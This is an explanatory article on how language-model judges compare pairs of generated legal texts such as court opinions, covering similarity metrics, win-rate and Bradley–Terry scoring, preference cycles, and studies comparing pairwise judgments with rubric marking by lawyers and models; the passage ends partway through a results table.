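# Pairwise comparison by language-model judges as a measure of generated legal text

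## What does a language model judge when it compares two court opinions?

To evaluate machine-written text by pairwise comparison, a researcher gives a judge model two texts written for the same task and instructs it to pick the better one. The researcher repeats this over many tasks and combines the choices into a score. Researchers who build systems that draft court opinions and other legal documents often use these scores to show that one system writes better than another.

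A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a program that computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions. It can produce a whole document by adding one likely piece after another. A *judge model* is a language model used to evaluate text. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge model J receives n candidate texts and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. The judge marks a single text when n = 1 and compares a pair when n = 2.

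The judge model receives a prompt containing the instructions and the candidate texts, and sometimes the facts of the case or the *reference opinion*, which is the opinion the court actually issued. It continues the prompt with a few words, such as "Text 2 is better", which the researcher records as a verdict. Unless the researcher also supplies the statute or connects the model to a legal database, any law the model applies comes from its training.

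The candidate texts include court opinions, legal briefs and exam answers. In *LegalChainReasoner*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to assess the "logical consistency and legal soundness" of generated Chinese criminal opinions. *AppellateGen* (2026) covers appellate judgments, and *BriefMe* (2025) covers parts of the briefs that lawyers file to argue a case. *BenGER* (2026) covers written exam answers that solve German legal cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models take the entrance exam for the Polish tribunal that hears public procurement disputes, an exam that includes drafting a judgment.

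Courts have begun testing AI drafting tools. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court started a pilot of an "AI clerk" from the company Learned Hand, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Six human judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarize motions and help with tentative rulings, mainly in civil cases. Attorneys at the Riverside court use it to draft research memoranda. The Los Angeles court says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks, but it gave CalMatters no detailed criteria. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 human judges in the US federal courts, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used some AI tool in their judicial work, but only 1.8% used one to draft filed documents such as orders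 or opinions, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026).

### The parts of a criminal opinion

A criminal opinion has a fairly fixed anatomy. The court finds facts, reasons from them to an offence and to the circumstances that make it graver or lighter, cites the provisions it applies, and imposes a sentence. Here is an invented example, much shorter than a real one:

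> On the evening of 4 March the defendant, Chen, showed a shop cashier a knife, demanded the money in the till and left with 800 yuan. Taking property by threat of violence is robbery. The knife is a reason for a heavier sentence, and Chen's admission of guilt in court is a reason for a lighter one. On balance, the sentence should be near the bottom of the statutory range. The court sentences Chen to 42 months in prison under Article 263 of the Criminal Law.

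Article 263 is a real provision of Chinese law. The passage that Shi and colleagues quote sets the sentence for robbery at three to ten years in prison (36 to 120 months).

An opinion has *logical consistency* if its parts do not contradict one another and its conclusion follows from its stated reasons. It has *legal soundness* if it correctly applies the law in force to the facts and cites real, relevant authority. A text can have either property without the other.

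Suppose a system generates an opinion with the same facts but gives the range for robbery as one to five years, places the case near the bottom of that range, and sentences Chen to 18 months. Each step follows from the one before. The opinion is consistent, and it is wrong in law, because the minimum is three years and nothing in the facts offers a ground for going below it. Now suppose another system states the offence, the article and the range correctly, concludes that the case belongs near the bottom of the range, and then imposes nine years. Every statement of law is right and nine years is a term that Article 263 allows, but the sentence contradicts the reasons given for it. (The border is not perfectly sharp. In many legal systems an appeal court could treat reasons that fail to support the sentence as a legal error in their own right.)

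Finding the two faults also requires different information. A careful reader can catch the nine-year sentence from the opinion alone, but must know or look up Article 263 to catch the 18 months. The same is true of a judge model. An instruction to pick the better text therefore gives the model at least two tasks, one of which depends on knowledge from outside the text.

Both kinds of fault occur in real output. Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik. The models did reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about procurement law, but none passed the written part, which gives candidates two hours to analyse a case. Their weaknesses included wrong citations of legal provisions and poor logical argument. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the result is better evidence of which errors to look for than of how often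 they occur today.

### Why similarity to the court's own text is a poor substitute

Before judge models, researchers mostly scored generated text by its similarity to a human-written text. Many legal studies still report these similarity scores alongside the judge model's scores, and three metrics appear repeatedly.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the share of a candidate text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Researchers usually combine the shares for runs of one to four words, and the formula penalises candidates that are shorter than the reference. In the terms *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) uses for its baselines, BLEU measures precision.

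ROUGE emphasises recall, which is how much of the reference reappears in the candidate. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the measure to compare automatic summaries with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The language model BERT converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in the reference, the metric finds the highest similarity to any token in the candidate, then averages these to get recall R. Doing the same for each token in the candidate gives precision P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people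 like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore agreed with human ratings of translations and image captions better than the older metrics did.

For an opinion, the trouble is that a few characters can carry the whole legal result. Take as the reference:

> The court sentences the defendant Chen to 42 months in prison for robbery.

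A candidate text that matches the reference except for "24 months" shares 12 of the reference's 13 words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 92%, even though it imposes a term one year below the legal minimum. Another candidate, "For robbery, Chen must serve three and a half years," gives the correct term but shares only three of those words, so its recall is 23%. The problem is worse in a full opinion, where one wrong number among several hundred matching words barely changes the score.

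BERTScore fixes the problem with paraphrase but not the problem with numbers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found the same problem with numbers in financial text. Two sentences that differed only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20% scored 0.97. In another test, BERTScore scored "increased by 4%" as closer to "increased by 40%" (0.976) than to "increased by 3.56%" (0.964). They attribute this to the software that splits text into tokens, which breaks numbers into fragments, and to the matching step, which then pairs a 4 with a 40 as near neighbours. The metric does detect some numerical differences. When they altered the figure in one sentence at random, it ranked the closest variant above the most distant one about 92% of the time. But when they compared changes across different sentences, using systematic edits such as a shifted decimal or a tenfold scale, accuracy fell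 to 48%, no better than guessing.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) runs a comparable test on law, using 373 small edits to two Quebec statutes on cars and road safety. Each edit is meant to change the legal effect and almost nothing else. For example, an edit might change *doit* (must) to *peut* (may), swap the insurer and the insured, or multiply an amount by ten. The edited sentences share on average 93% of their words with the originals. One version of BERTScore gave them 0.982, compared with 1.000 for an identical sentence and 0.193 for an unrelated statutory sentence. Changing the legal effect therefore lowered the score by only about 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated sentences. No lawyers rated the edits, so the labels saying that the legal effect changed rely on how each edit was defined, though few lawyers would dispute that "must" and "may" differ.

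A judge model did better on the same sentences, but still not well. It gave the altered clauses an average of 6.69 on a ten-point scale, with one point deducted for each listed legal error. It reacted far more strongly to the alterations when given a plain instruction instead of the list, so much of the leniency came from the marking scheme.

### Expert review, reliability and validity

Lawyers could read the texts instead, but few researchers can afford much of this review. The reviewer must know the field and the jurisdiction, read the facts and the opinion, look up each provision, and check that each authority exists and supports the point. If ten systems each write opinions for 1,000 cases and a lawyer spends fifteen minutes on each opinion, the review takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and every revision of a system produces new opinions to review. Studies therefore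 tend to have experts check the judge model on a small sample and leave the rest to the model. For *AppellateGen*, four legal experts evaluated 50 cases. Karp and colleagues object that averages offer little reassurance in law, where the aim is "always correct" and not "correct on average".

Experts also disagree with one another. Baral reanalysed 297 insurance clauses that a GPT-4 model had rewritten in simpler language. Five law students had rated, from 1 to 10, how well each rewrite kept the legal meaning. Three of them averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34, and for 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest marks were at least six points apart. A single reader's mark on this material depends as much on the reader as on the clause, although practising lawyers might agree more closely than students.

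The students' disagreement is a problem of *reliability*, the degree to which repeated or independent judgments agree. *Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. Suppose a judge model compares the two opinions on Chen a hundred times. One opinion has the lawful 42 months and the other has the unlawful 18. If the model picks the 18-month opinion every time because the prose is smoother, its verdicts are perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of legal soundness. If it picks each opinion about half the time, the verdicts are unreliable, and no single verdict is good evidence of soundness either. Repeating a comparison can expose unreliability, but establishing validity takes an outside standard, such as the statute or a qualified reader.

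Even agreement with human readers can mislead. In the insurance data, the difference in length between the original clause and the rewrite had a correlation of 0.64 with the students' average marks (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none), compared with 0.48 for the best similarity metric. Length tracked the marks because the students took off a point for each error, and their most frequent complaint was missing content, which makes a clause shorter. On the edited statutes, where the law changes but the length does not, the same measure barely changed. It would also fail to distinguish two opinions that differ only in whether they give Chen 18 months or 42.

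## How does a choice between two texts become a score?

A pairwise comparison begins with a prompt. To compare the two opinions on Chen, one with the lawful 42 months and the other with the unlawful 18, a researcher might write:

> Task: Two systems each wrote a criminal opinion from the facts below. Decide which is better.
>
> Facts: On the evening of 4 March the defendant, Chen, showed a shop cashier a knife (and so on).
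>
> Criteria: The parts of the opinion should agree with one another, and the opinion should apply the law correctly.
>
> Reference opinion: (the text the court issued)
>
> Text 1: (the 42-month opinion)
>
> Text 2: (the 18-month opinion)
>
> Answer "1", "2" or "tie".

The only essential parts are the two candidate texts and the instruction to choose. Studies differ in how they handle the other parts, and these differences affect what a verdict means.

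The prompt gives the model criteria for comparing the two texts. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) prints a typical general-purpose prompt for GPT-4, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and instructs the model to disregard the order, length and names of the two answers. Creativity has little value in a court opinion, and accuracy is the only criterion on the list that covers the law. Researchers can also collect a separate verdict on each criterion. In *GOPO* (2026), a study of a training method, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked a winner on each of five criteria, and the answer that won most of them won the comparison.

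A reference opinion gives the model something to check against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had it solve each problem alone and put its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. A legal reference is less conclusive than a mathematical one. A 40-month sentence for Chen would be as lawful as the court's 42 months, but a model that treats the court's figure as the only right answer would wrongly mark it down.

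Researchers also decide which verdicts the judge can give. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) permits a tie only if the two answers are indistinguishable. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". That split would be useful in law, because an ordinary verdict only compares the two texts with each other. If one opinion sentences Chen to 18 months and the other to 24, one of them can still win even though both prison terms are below the legal minimum.

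Many prompts, including the one in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, request a short explanation before the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether this helps in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), using pairs of chatbot answers for which the better one was already known. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. For the stronger GPT-4o, the effect was small and went in opposite directions on two benchmarks.

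### The second call, with the order swapped

Judge models tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so researchers often run every comparison twice. In the second call, the 18-month opinion becomes Text 1 and the 42-month opinion becomes Text 2. Under the conservative rule that Zheng and colleagues apply, a text wins only if the model prefers it in both orders, and a split verdict counts as a tie. A model that always picked Text 1 would produce only ties under this rule, but it would name a winner every time if each comparison were run once.

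The rule discards the probabilities that a language model computes for "1" and "2" before it writes either one. Suppose the model gives the 42-month opinion a probability of 0.9 when that opinion comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, so a researcher following the rule records a tie. A researcher who averages the probabilities before taking a verdict gets 0.65 and records a win for the 42-month opinion.

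Wang and colleagues compared these two procedures, giving one point for the right winner and half a point for a tie. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and "better", "equal" and "worse" as the permitted verdicts, combining finished verdicts scored 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first scored 73.1%. Averaging changes the result only for pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed, so a judge that is less sensitive to order has less to gain from it.

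Averaging first also has a drawback, because it records a firm winner even when the model's preference was nearly even. The mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the averaged preference as a fraction instead of rounding it to a verdict left accuracy at about 73% and reduced the error to 0.222. Researchers need the model's probabilities to use this method, and some commercial providers do not supply them.

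### From verdicts to a win rate

After running the comparison on many cases, the researcher counts the results. A common formula for the win rate counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of cases

Suppose system A and system B each write opinions for 100 cases. The judge model prefers A's opinion in both orders in 45 cases, prefers B's in both orders in 25, and splits in 30. Each split counts as half a win for each system, so A's win rate is (45 + 15)/100 = 60%, and B's is 40%.

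Counting a split as half a point gives the same score as averaging A's win rates in the two orders. Suppose the model picked whichever text came first in all 30 splits. A then wins 75% of cases when its text comes first and 45% when it comes second, which averages to 60%. A researcher who makes one call per case and puts the texts in random order would also get 60% on average. Zheng and colleagues mention random order as an alternative that works at large scale, and *GOPO* uses it. It halves the number of calls, but the score varies more by chance in a small sample.

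Other ways of treating ties give different win rates for the same verdicts. If the researcher drops the ties, A's win rate is 45/70, or 64%. If only outright wins count, it is 45%. The difference matters more when ties are frequent. Two of the judge models in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* returned ties in 58% of comparisons. At that rate, a system that won every decided comparison would have a win rate of 71% if ties counted as half a win, and 100% if they were dropped.

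These formulas give every case the same weight, no matter how much better the winning text is. A system can therefore score 90% by writing slightly smoother prose than its rival in 90 cases out of 100, even if it imposes an unlawful sentence in the other 10.

### Putting several systems on one scale

With more than two systems, the simplest summary is the average win rate, which Zheng and colleagues define as the mean of a system's win rates against all the others. This average depends on which other systems are included. If B wins 40% of cases against A and 60% against a third system, C, its average is 50%. Adding a weak system that loses to B in 90% of cases raises B's average to 63%, even though B's opinions have not changed.

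The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The odds that i beats j are therefore exp(θᵢ − θⱼ). They depend only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every θ does not change the odds.

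Suppose A beats B in 60% of cases and B beats C in 60%. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so θ_A − θ_B and θ_B − θ_C are both ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Their sum is θ_A − θ_C ≈ 0.811, so the odds that A beats C are exp(0.811) ≈ 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The model therefore predicts, without any direct comparison of A and C, that A beats C with probability 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

If the researcher does compare A and C, the result may differ from the prediction. The usual method of fitting, called maximum likelihood, chooses the strengths that make all the observed verdicts together as probable as possible. Suppose A beats C in 75 of 100 cases, with 100 cases for each of the other two pairs as well. The fitted model then predicts 62% for A against B, 62% for B against C and 73% for A against C. It matches none of the three results exactly, because two differences in strength have to account for three win rates. (A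 system that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength, so researchers usually add a small fraction of an artificial win to each side.)

The same model can score individual texts. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rank up to about a thousand machine-written texts, each with its own θ. The paper also extends the model to use the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives text i a probability of 0.9 of being better than text j, the comparison counts as nine-tenths of a win for i and one-tenth for j, so an uncertain verdict moves the scores less than a confident one.

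### Cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No single scale can represent this, because it would require θ_A > θ_B > θ_C > θ_A. If each winner is chosen in 60% of comparisons, the fitted strengths are all equal, and the predicted win rate for every pair is 50%, as is each system's average win rate. A reader who has only these summaries would conclude that the three systems are equally good, even though the judge model chooses one system more often than the other in every pair.

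Cycles can arise even if the judge model is perfectly orderly on each criterion. Suppose it ranks three opinions as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | A | B | C |
| Legal soundness | B | C | A |
| Style | C | A | B |

If the opinion that wins most criteria wins the comparison, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B on consistency and style, B beats C on consistency and soundness, and C beats A on soundness and style. The majority vote in *GOPO* could produce such cycles. A single overall verdict could too, if the model gives weight to different qualities in different pairs.

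Noise alone can explain a cycle among nearly equal texts. Three forced choices among three texts have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Because Liusie and colleagues use probabilities, a cycle of 51% preferences has almost no effect on their fitted scores. A cycle of 90% preferences is a real conflict, which no method that gives each text one number, including theirs, can represent.

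Another approach is to have the judge model rank all the texts in one answer, since a ranked list cannot contain a cycle. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on sets of six chatbot answers. The order of two answers in the list matched unanimous human preferences 86.8% of the time. With a different prompt, the model first wrote out its preference for every pair, and those preferences matched 80.8% of the time. The pairwise preferences were at some disadvantage because the model considered each pair in only one order. When the model's preferences among three texts form a cycle, a ranking also hides it, because the model has to put one of them first and the reader cannot tell that the choice was arbitrary.

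The danger is greatest in studies that save money by comparing every system with a single baseline. In the 60% cycle above, a researcher who uses C as the baseline finds that B beats C in 60% of cases and A beats C in only 40%. The researcher therefore ranks B above A, even though A beats B when the two are compared directly. Researchers can detect cycles only by comparing the systems with one another and looking at the results for each pair separately.

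### The number of pairs

Comparing every system with every other takes many more calls as systems are added. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls per case. Three systems need 6 calls, five need 20 and ten need 90. The ten systems and 1,000 cases in the earlier estimate of expert reading time would need 90,000 calls, each with two full opinions in the prompt. Marking the texts one at a time would take 10,000.

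Researchers can run a sample of the comparisons instead. Liusie and colleagues tested this on news summaries, with 16 summaries of each article, which gives 240 ordered comparisons per article. They measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the human ratings. With the small model FlanT5-3B as the judge, scoring each summary by the share of its comparisons it won gave a correlation of 0.436 when all 240 comparisons were used. With a random 48 of them, the correlation fell to 0.341, because some summaries happened to be compared with stronger summaries than others were. The version of Bradley–Terry that uses probabilities fell only from 0.443 to 0.426.

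With more texts, a larger share of the comparisons can be skipped. A set of 1,056 short stories has more than 1.1 million possible ordered comparisons. With Llama2-13B as the judge, ten comparisons per story gave a correlation of 0.418 with human ratings of coherence, and fifty gave 0.421. Choosing the pairs deliberately helps a little more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two texts of similar quality is the most informative, because the result is nearly certain in advance when one text is much better.

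Sampling reduces the number of comparisons but does not make the scores more valid. A correlation of about 0.4 is modest, and these judge models are small and several years old. The texts were also much shorter than most court opinions. For a legal evaluation, the useful result is that a researcher can compare a random selection of pairs for each case and still place all the systems on one scale. The number of comparisons needed depends on how precise the scores have to be.

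### Choosing one winner from several texts

In a *best-of-several choice*, the judge model sees all the candidate texts in one prompt and picks the best. The usual summary is the *first-choice share*, the percentage of cases in which the model picks a given system's text. With five systems and 1,200 cases, this design takes 1,200 calls, compared with 24,000 for judging every pair in both orders.

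Shi and colleagues used this design, although they call their metric "GPTScore-pairwise". Their prompt contains a reference opinion and a numbered list of generated opinions, and it ends with "Please answer which text is better-generated." Each of their main comparisons included five generated texts. Two came from older systems, AttS2S and BART. The other three came from one language model used alone, with the text of the relevant statutes, and with the LegalChainReasoner method, which breaks each statute into a premise, a situation and a sentencing range. They repeated the comparison with three language models. The table gives the first-choice shares on their larger test set, in per cent.

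| System | Field with Llama-3.2-3B | Field with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Field with Lawyer-Llama-13B-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttS2S | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BART | 28.97 | 21.68 | 9.87 |
| Language model alone | 4.10 | 6.61 | 13.97 |
| With statutes | 14.90 | 20.75 | 25.27 |
| With LegalChainReasoner | 52.05 | 50.96 | 50.88 |

(The paper's main table has only an average for BART, 20.16, and an appendix lists its three separate shares. They belong to the fields shown here because each column then adds up to 100, apart from rounding.)

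BART's share falls from 29% to 10% when the other models in the comparison change, though its opinions stay the same. In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed BART and AttS2S and added a version of Llama that received the broken-down statutes as plain text. The share of the full method, LegalChainReasoner with Llama, rose from 52.05% to 64.26%. Its scores on every other metric are identical in the two tests, so the increase comes from the change in the other models, not from its opinions.

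A first-choice share cannot be read as a win rate, because a random choice gives each text 50% in a pair, 25% in a field of four and 20% in a field of five. A share of 52% is therefore a strong result in a field of five but close to a draw in a pair. The share also does not show the order of the losers. A system whose opinion came second in every case would have a share of zero, the same as one that came last in every case.

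Adding a similar opinion can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A's opinion is better than B's in 60% of cases, and the researcher adds a near-copy of A's. The judge model now splits its former choices of A evenly between A and the copy. The shares become 30% for A, 30% for the copy and 40% for B, so B ranks first although it loses to each of the others in a direct comparison. This matters in practice when three of the five texts come from versions of the same language model.

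A researcher could convert first-choice shares into pairwise win rates if the ratio between two systems' shares stayed the same whichever other systems were present. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to larger fields, makes this assumption by giving system i a share of exp(θᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over the whole field. The Llama results do not fit it. In the field of five, the model alone has 4.10% and the version with statutes has 14.90%, which implies that the model alone would win 22% of direct comparisons between them. In the field of four, the shares are 8.79% and 17.49%, which implies 33%. The researcher therefore has to compare two opinions directly to find out how often one beats the other.

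Asking a judge to pick the best of several texts also makes it harder to control for the order in which they appear. Two texts can be ordered in two ways and five in 120, though five calls are enough to put each text in each position once. Shi and colleagues do not describe reordering the candidates.

### The original GPTScore and the later name

The name "GPTScore" originally belonged to a method that involves no choice at all. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, start from the idea that a language model gives a higher probability to a good text than to a poor one, provided the prompt describes what "good" means. They define the score as

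GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

Here h is the candidate text and hₜ is its token at position t. d is the task description, a is the definition of the quality to be assessed, and S is any supporting material, such as a source document or a reference text. The template T combines d, a and S into a prompt. The weight wₜ could make some tokens count more than others, but in the experiments all tokens count equally.

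For a summary, the prompt might be an instruction to write a fluent and grammatical summary of an article, followed by the article. The researcher supplies the finished summary, rather than having the model write one, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a text of three tokens has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30. With weights of 1, the score is the sum of these logarithms, about −4.6, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, 0.01. Every additional token lowers this sum, so comparing texts of different lengths fairly requires averaging per token.

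Fu and colleagues tested the method with 19 language models on dialogue, summarization, machine translation and the conversion of data into text. They did not test it on legal documents, where the formula may barely penalize a serious error. Suppose the model gives "42" a probability of 0.05 at the point where Chen's opinion states the sentence, and gives "18" a probability of 0.04. At that token, the unlawful sentence lowers the score by only 0.22. One slightly unusual word elsewhere in the opinion could lower the score as much.

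A researcher can compute this score for two opinions and declare the higher-scoring one the winner, but the language model will have processed each opinion separately, without judging either one. *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes an implicit score, computed from token probabilities, from an explicit score that the model writes as a number, and it tests direct pairwise comparison separately from both.

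Shi and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues for GPTScore and say they use a variant, "GPTScore-pairwise". They attribute the variant to a survey by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (NLG is natural language generation). The survey was published in the proceedings of the EMNLP conference in November 2024. Its preprint does not contain the name "GPTScore-pairwise". The preprint lists GPTScore among "probability-based" methods and treats pairwise comparison as a separate category, with other systems as examples.

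Shi and colleagues appear to have based their prompt on the survey's sample pairwise prompt, which supplies a source document and two generated texts and ends "Please answer which text is better-generated and more consistent." They replaced the source document with the court's opinion, allowed any number of texts instead of two, and left out "and more consistent". They probably joined the name of one method in the survey to the sample prompt for another. Keeping the missing words would not have ensured that the judge assessed logical consistency, because a neighbouring prompt in the survey uses "consistent" to mean consistent with the source document.

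Shi and colleagues also write that the pairwise variant "has been shown to be more effective". The survey's table of results does not support this, because it includes no pairwise method. For the news summaries, the table lists average correlations with human ratings of 0.192 for ROUGE-1, 0.417 for GPTScore and 0.514 for G-Eval, which has GPT-4 work through the evaluation in steps and then give a mark.

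## Does comparing texts work better than marking them one at a time?

The idea that comparison works better than marking is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set it out in 1927, in "A Law of Comparative Judgment", arguing that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. In Thurstone's model, a reader's impression of a text varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average. The reader prefers text A to text B whenever the impression of A happens to be the higher, so

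P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two averages, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are one σ apart, A wins 84% of comparisons. A researcher can also estimate the distance between the texts from the wins. The Bradley–Terry model does this with a slightly different curve.

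The alternative to pairwise comparison is *absolute scoring*, in which a reader marks one text on a fixed scale without seeing a rival text. Its weakness is that readers use the scale differently. Suppose a strict lawyer marks the two opinions on Chen at 4 and 2 out of 10, and a lenient lawyer marks them at 8 and 6. Their marks for each opinion differ by four points, but both lawyers prefer the same one. Differences in strictness may explain part of the gap between the ratings that law students gave Baral's insurance clauses. Comparison would remove that part, but it would not help where the students disagreed about which rewrites were good.

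Essay examiners usually mark with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, each with points. A rubric holds every reader to the same criteria and records the reasons for a mark. But it can miss qualities that its author did not foresee, and a reader's overall impression can influence the marks on separate criteria. Some education researchers therefore have examiners compare essays in pairs and compute a scale from the results. According to *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024), this gives highly reliable scores, but the number of pairs grows too fast for large examinations.

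### Early tests on language models

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, applied the idea to judge models. They used two families of small open models, FlanT5 and Llama2-chat, with at most 13 billion parameters. Each model marked texts from 1 to 10 and, in a separate run, compared every pair of texts in both orders. The texts were news summaries, podcast summaries, conversational replies and sentences generated from data. The measure of success was again the Spearman correlation with human ratings.

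Comparing texts worked much better than marking them one at a time in most of these tests. For the coherence of news summaries, FlanT5-3B's correlation was 0.145 with marking and 0.512 with comparison, and Llama2-chat-13B's rose from 0.099 to 0.409. For podcast summaries, Llama2-chat-13B's correlation rose from 0.253 to 0.455.

Marking sometimes worked better than comparison. FlanT5-3B was much better at judging whether a generated sentence expressed its data correctly when it marked sentences (0.385) than when it compared them (0.128). G-Eval, a better marking procedure that averages the possible marks weighted by their probabilities, also closed part of the gap. It raised Llama2-chat-13B to 0.532 on coherence, above that model's result for comparison, but comparison stayed ahead in most other settings.

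The study also tests pairwise comparison against the original GPTScore, which the survey cited by Shi and colleagues does not. On news summaries, pairwise comparison did better on three of four qualities with FlanT5-3B as the judge, but GPTScore did better on three of four with the larger FlanT5-11B. These results do not generally support the statement that a pairwise variant is more effective.

These results are now dated. Even in 2023, the much larger ChatGPT reached 0.451 on coherence by marking texts one at a time, and Liusie and colleagues suggest that only large models can use a marking scale well. Comparison may have worked better partly because the models were weak, so its advantage needed testing again on stronger models and on legal text.

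### A test with practising lawyers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers for *JudgmentBench* to evaluate the same legal work both by comparing texts and by marking them one at a time. Eleven came from two large US law firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10. The 30 tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. They included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting counterarguments to a brief, but not writing a court opinion.

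A researcher comparing two ways of judging quality needs to know which text is better without relying on either method. Yang and colleagues tried to set the quality in advance by having Claude Opus 4.6 write each document to a profile with six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The prompt set all six to "excellent", all six to "good" or all six to "intermediate". A lawyer with more than 30 years of practice reviewed several ways of producing differences in quality and found this one realistic. The researchers generated 50 versions for every task and level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

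For each task, a lawyer received one text from each level. The lawyer marked the three texts with Harvey's rubric on one task and compared the three possible pairs on the next, with no ties allowed. The rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria and deducted points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. The study collected 1,539 rubric marks and 1,530 preferences.

The first measure pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task and ranks the three levels, by average mark for rubrics and by Bradley–Terry strength for comparisons. The mean Spearman correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The second measure uses individual judgments. Lawyers preferred the text intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. With rubrics, that text had the higher mark in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50% in either format.

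Comparison looks far stronger on the first measure because pooling preferences reduces noise. There were about 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The correlation could therefore be 0.908 even if individual lawyers picked the "wrong" text in a third of comparisons.

Pooling lawyers' marks could not correct the rubrics' errors, because the errors were not random. The average mark put "excellent" above "good" in only 53% of tasks, and more lawyers using the same criteria would have converged on the same order. When a criterion could have separated two texts, both earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. For example, a thorough memo and a superficial one may both earn a point for finding a change-of-control clause. Different rubrics might have done better.

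Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice chose the text intended to be better in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. This casts some doubt on treating the intended order as correct, but the senior group had only seven lawyers, so the gap may be partly chance.

Comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgment against 4.73 for a rubric mark. Three texts need either three comparisons or three marks, so comparing them takes about 6 minutes and marking them about 14. This time advantage disappears with more texts. At these speeds, comparing every pair of six texts takes about as long as marking all six, and ten texts would take 86 minutes to compare and 47 to mark. The lawyers in this study also read each text twice in their three comparisons, which probably made the second reading quicker.

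### Judge models on the same texts

Yang and colleagues then gave the same task to eight judge models. All eight recovered the intended order better when they compared texts than when they used the rubrics. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the text meant to be better was ranked higher, for the lawyers and five of the models.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9 | 54.2 |
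| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0 | 46.5 |
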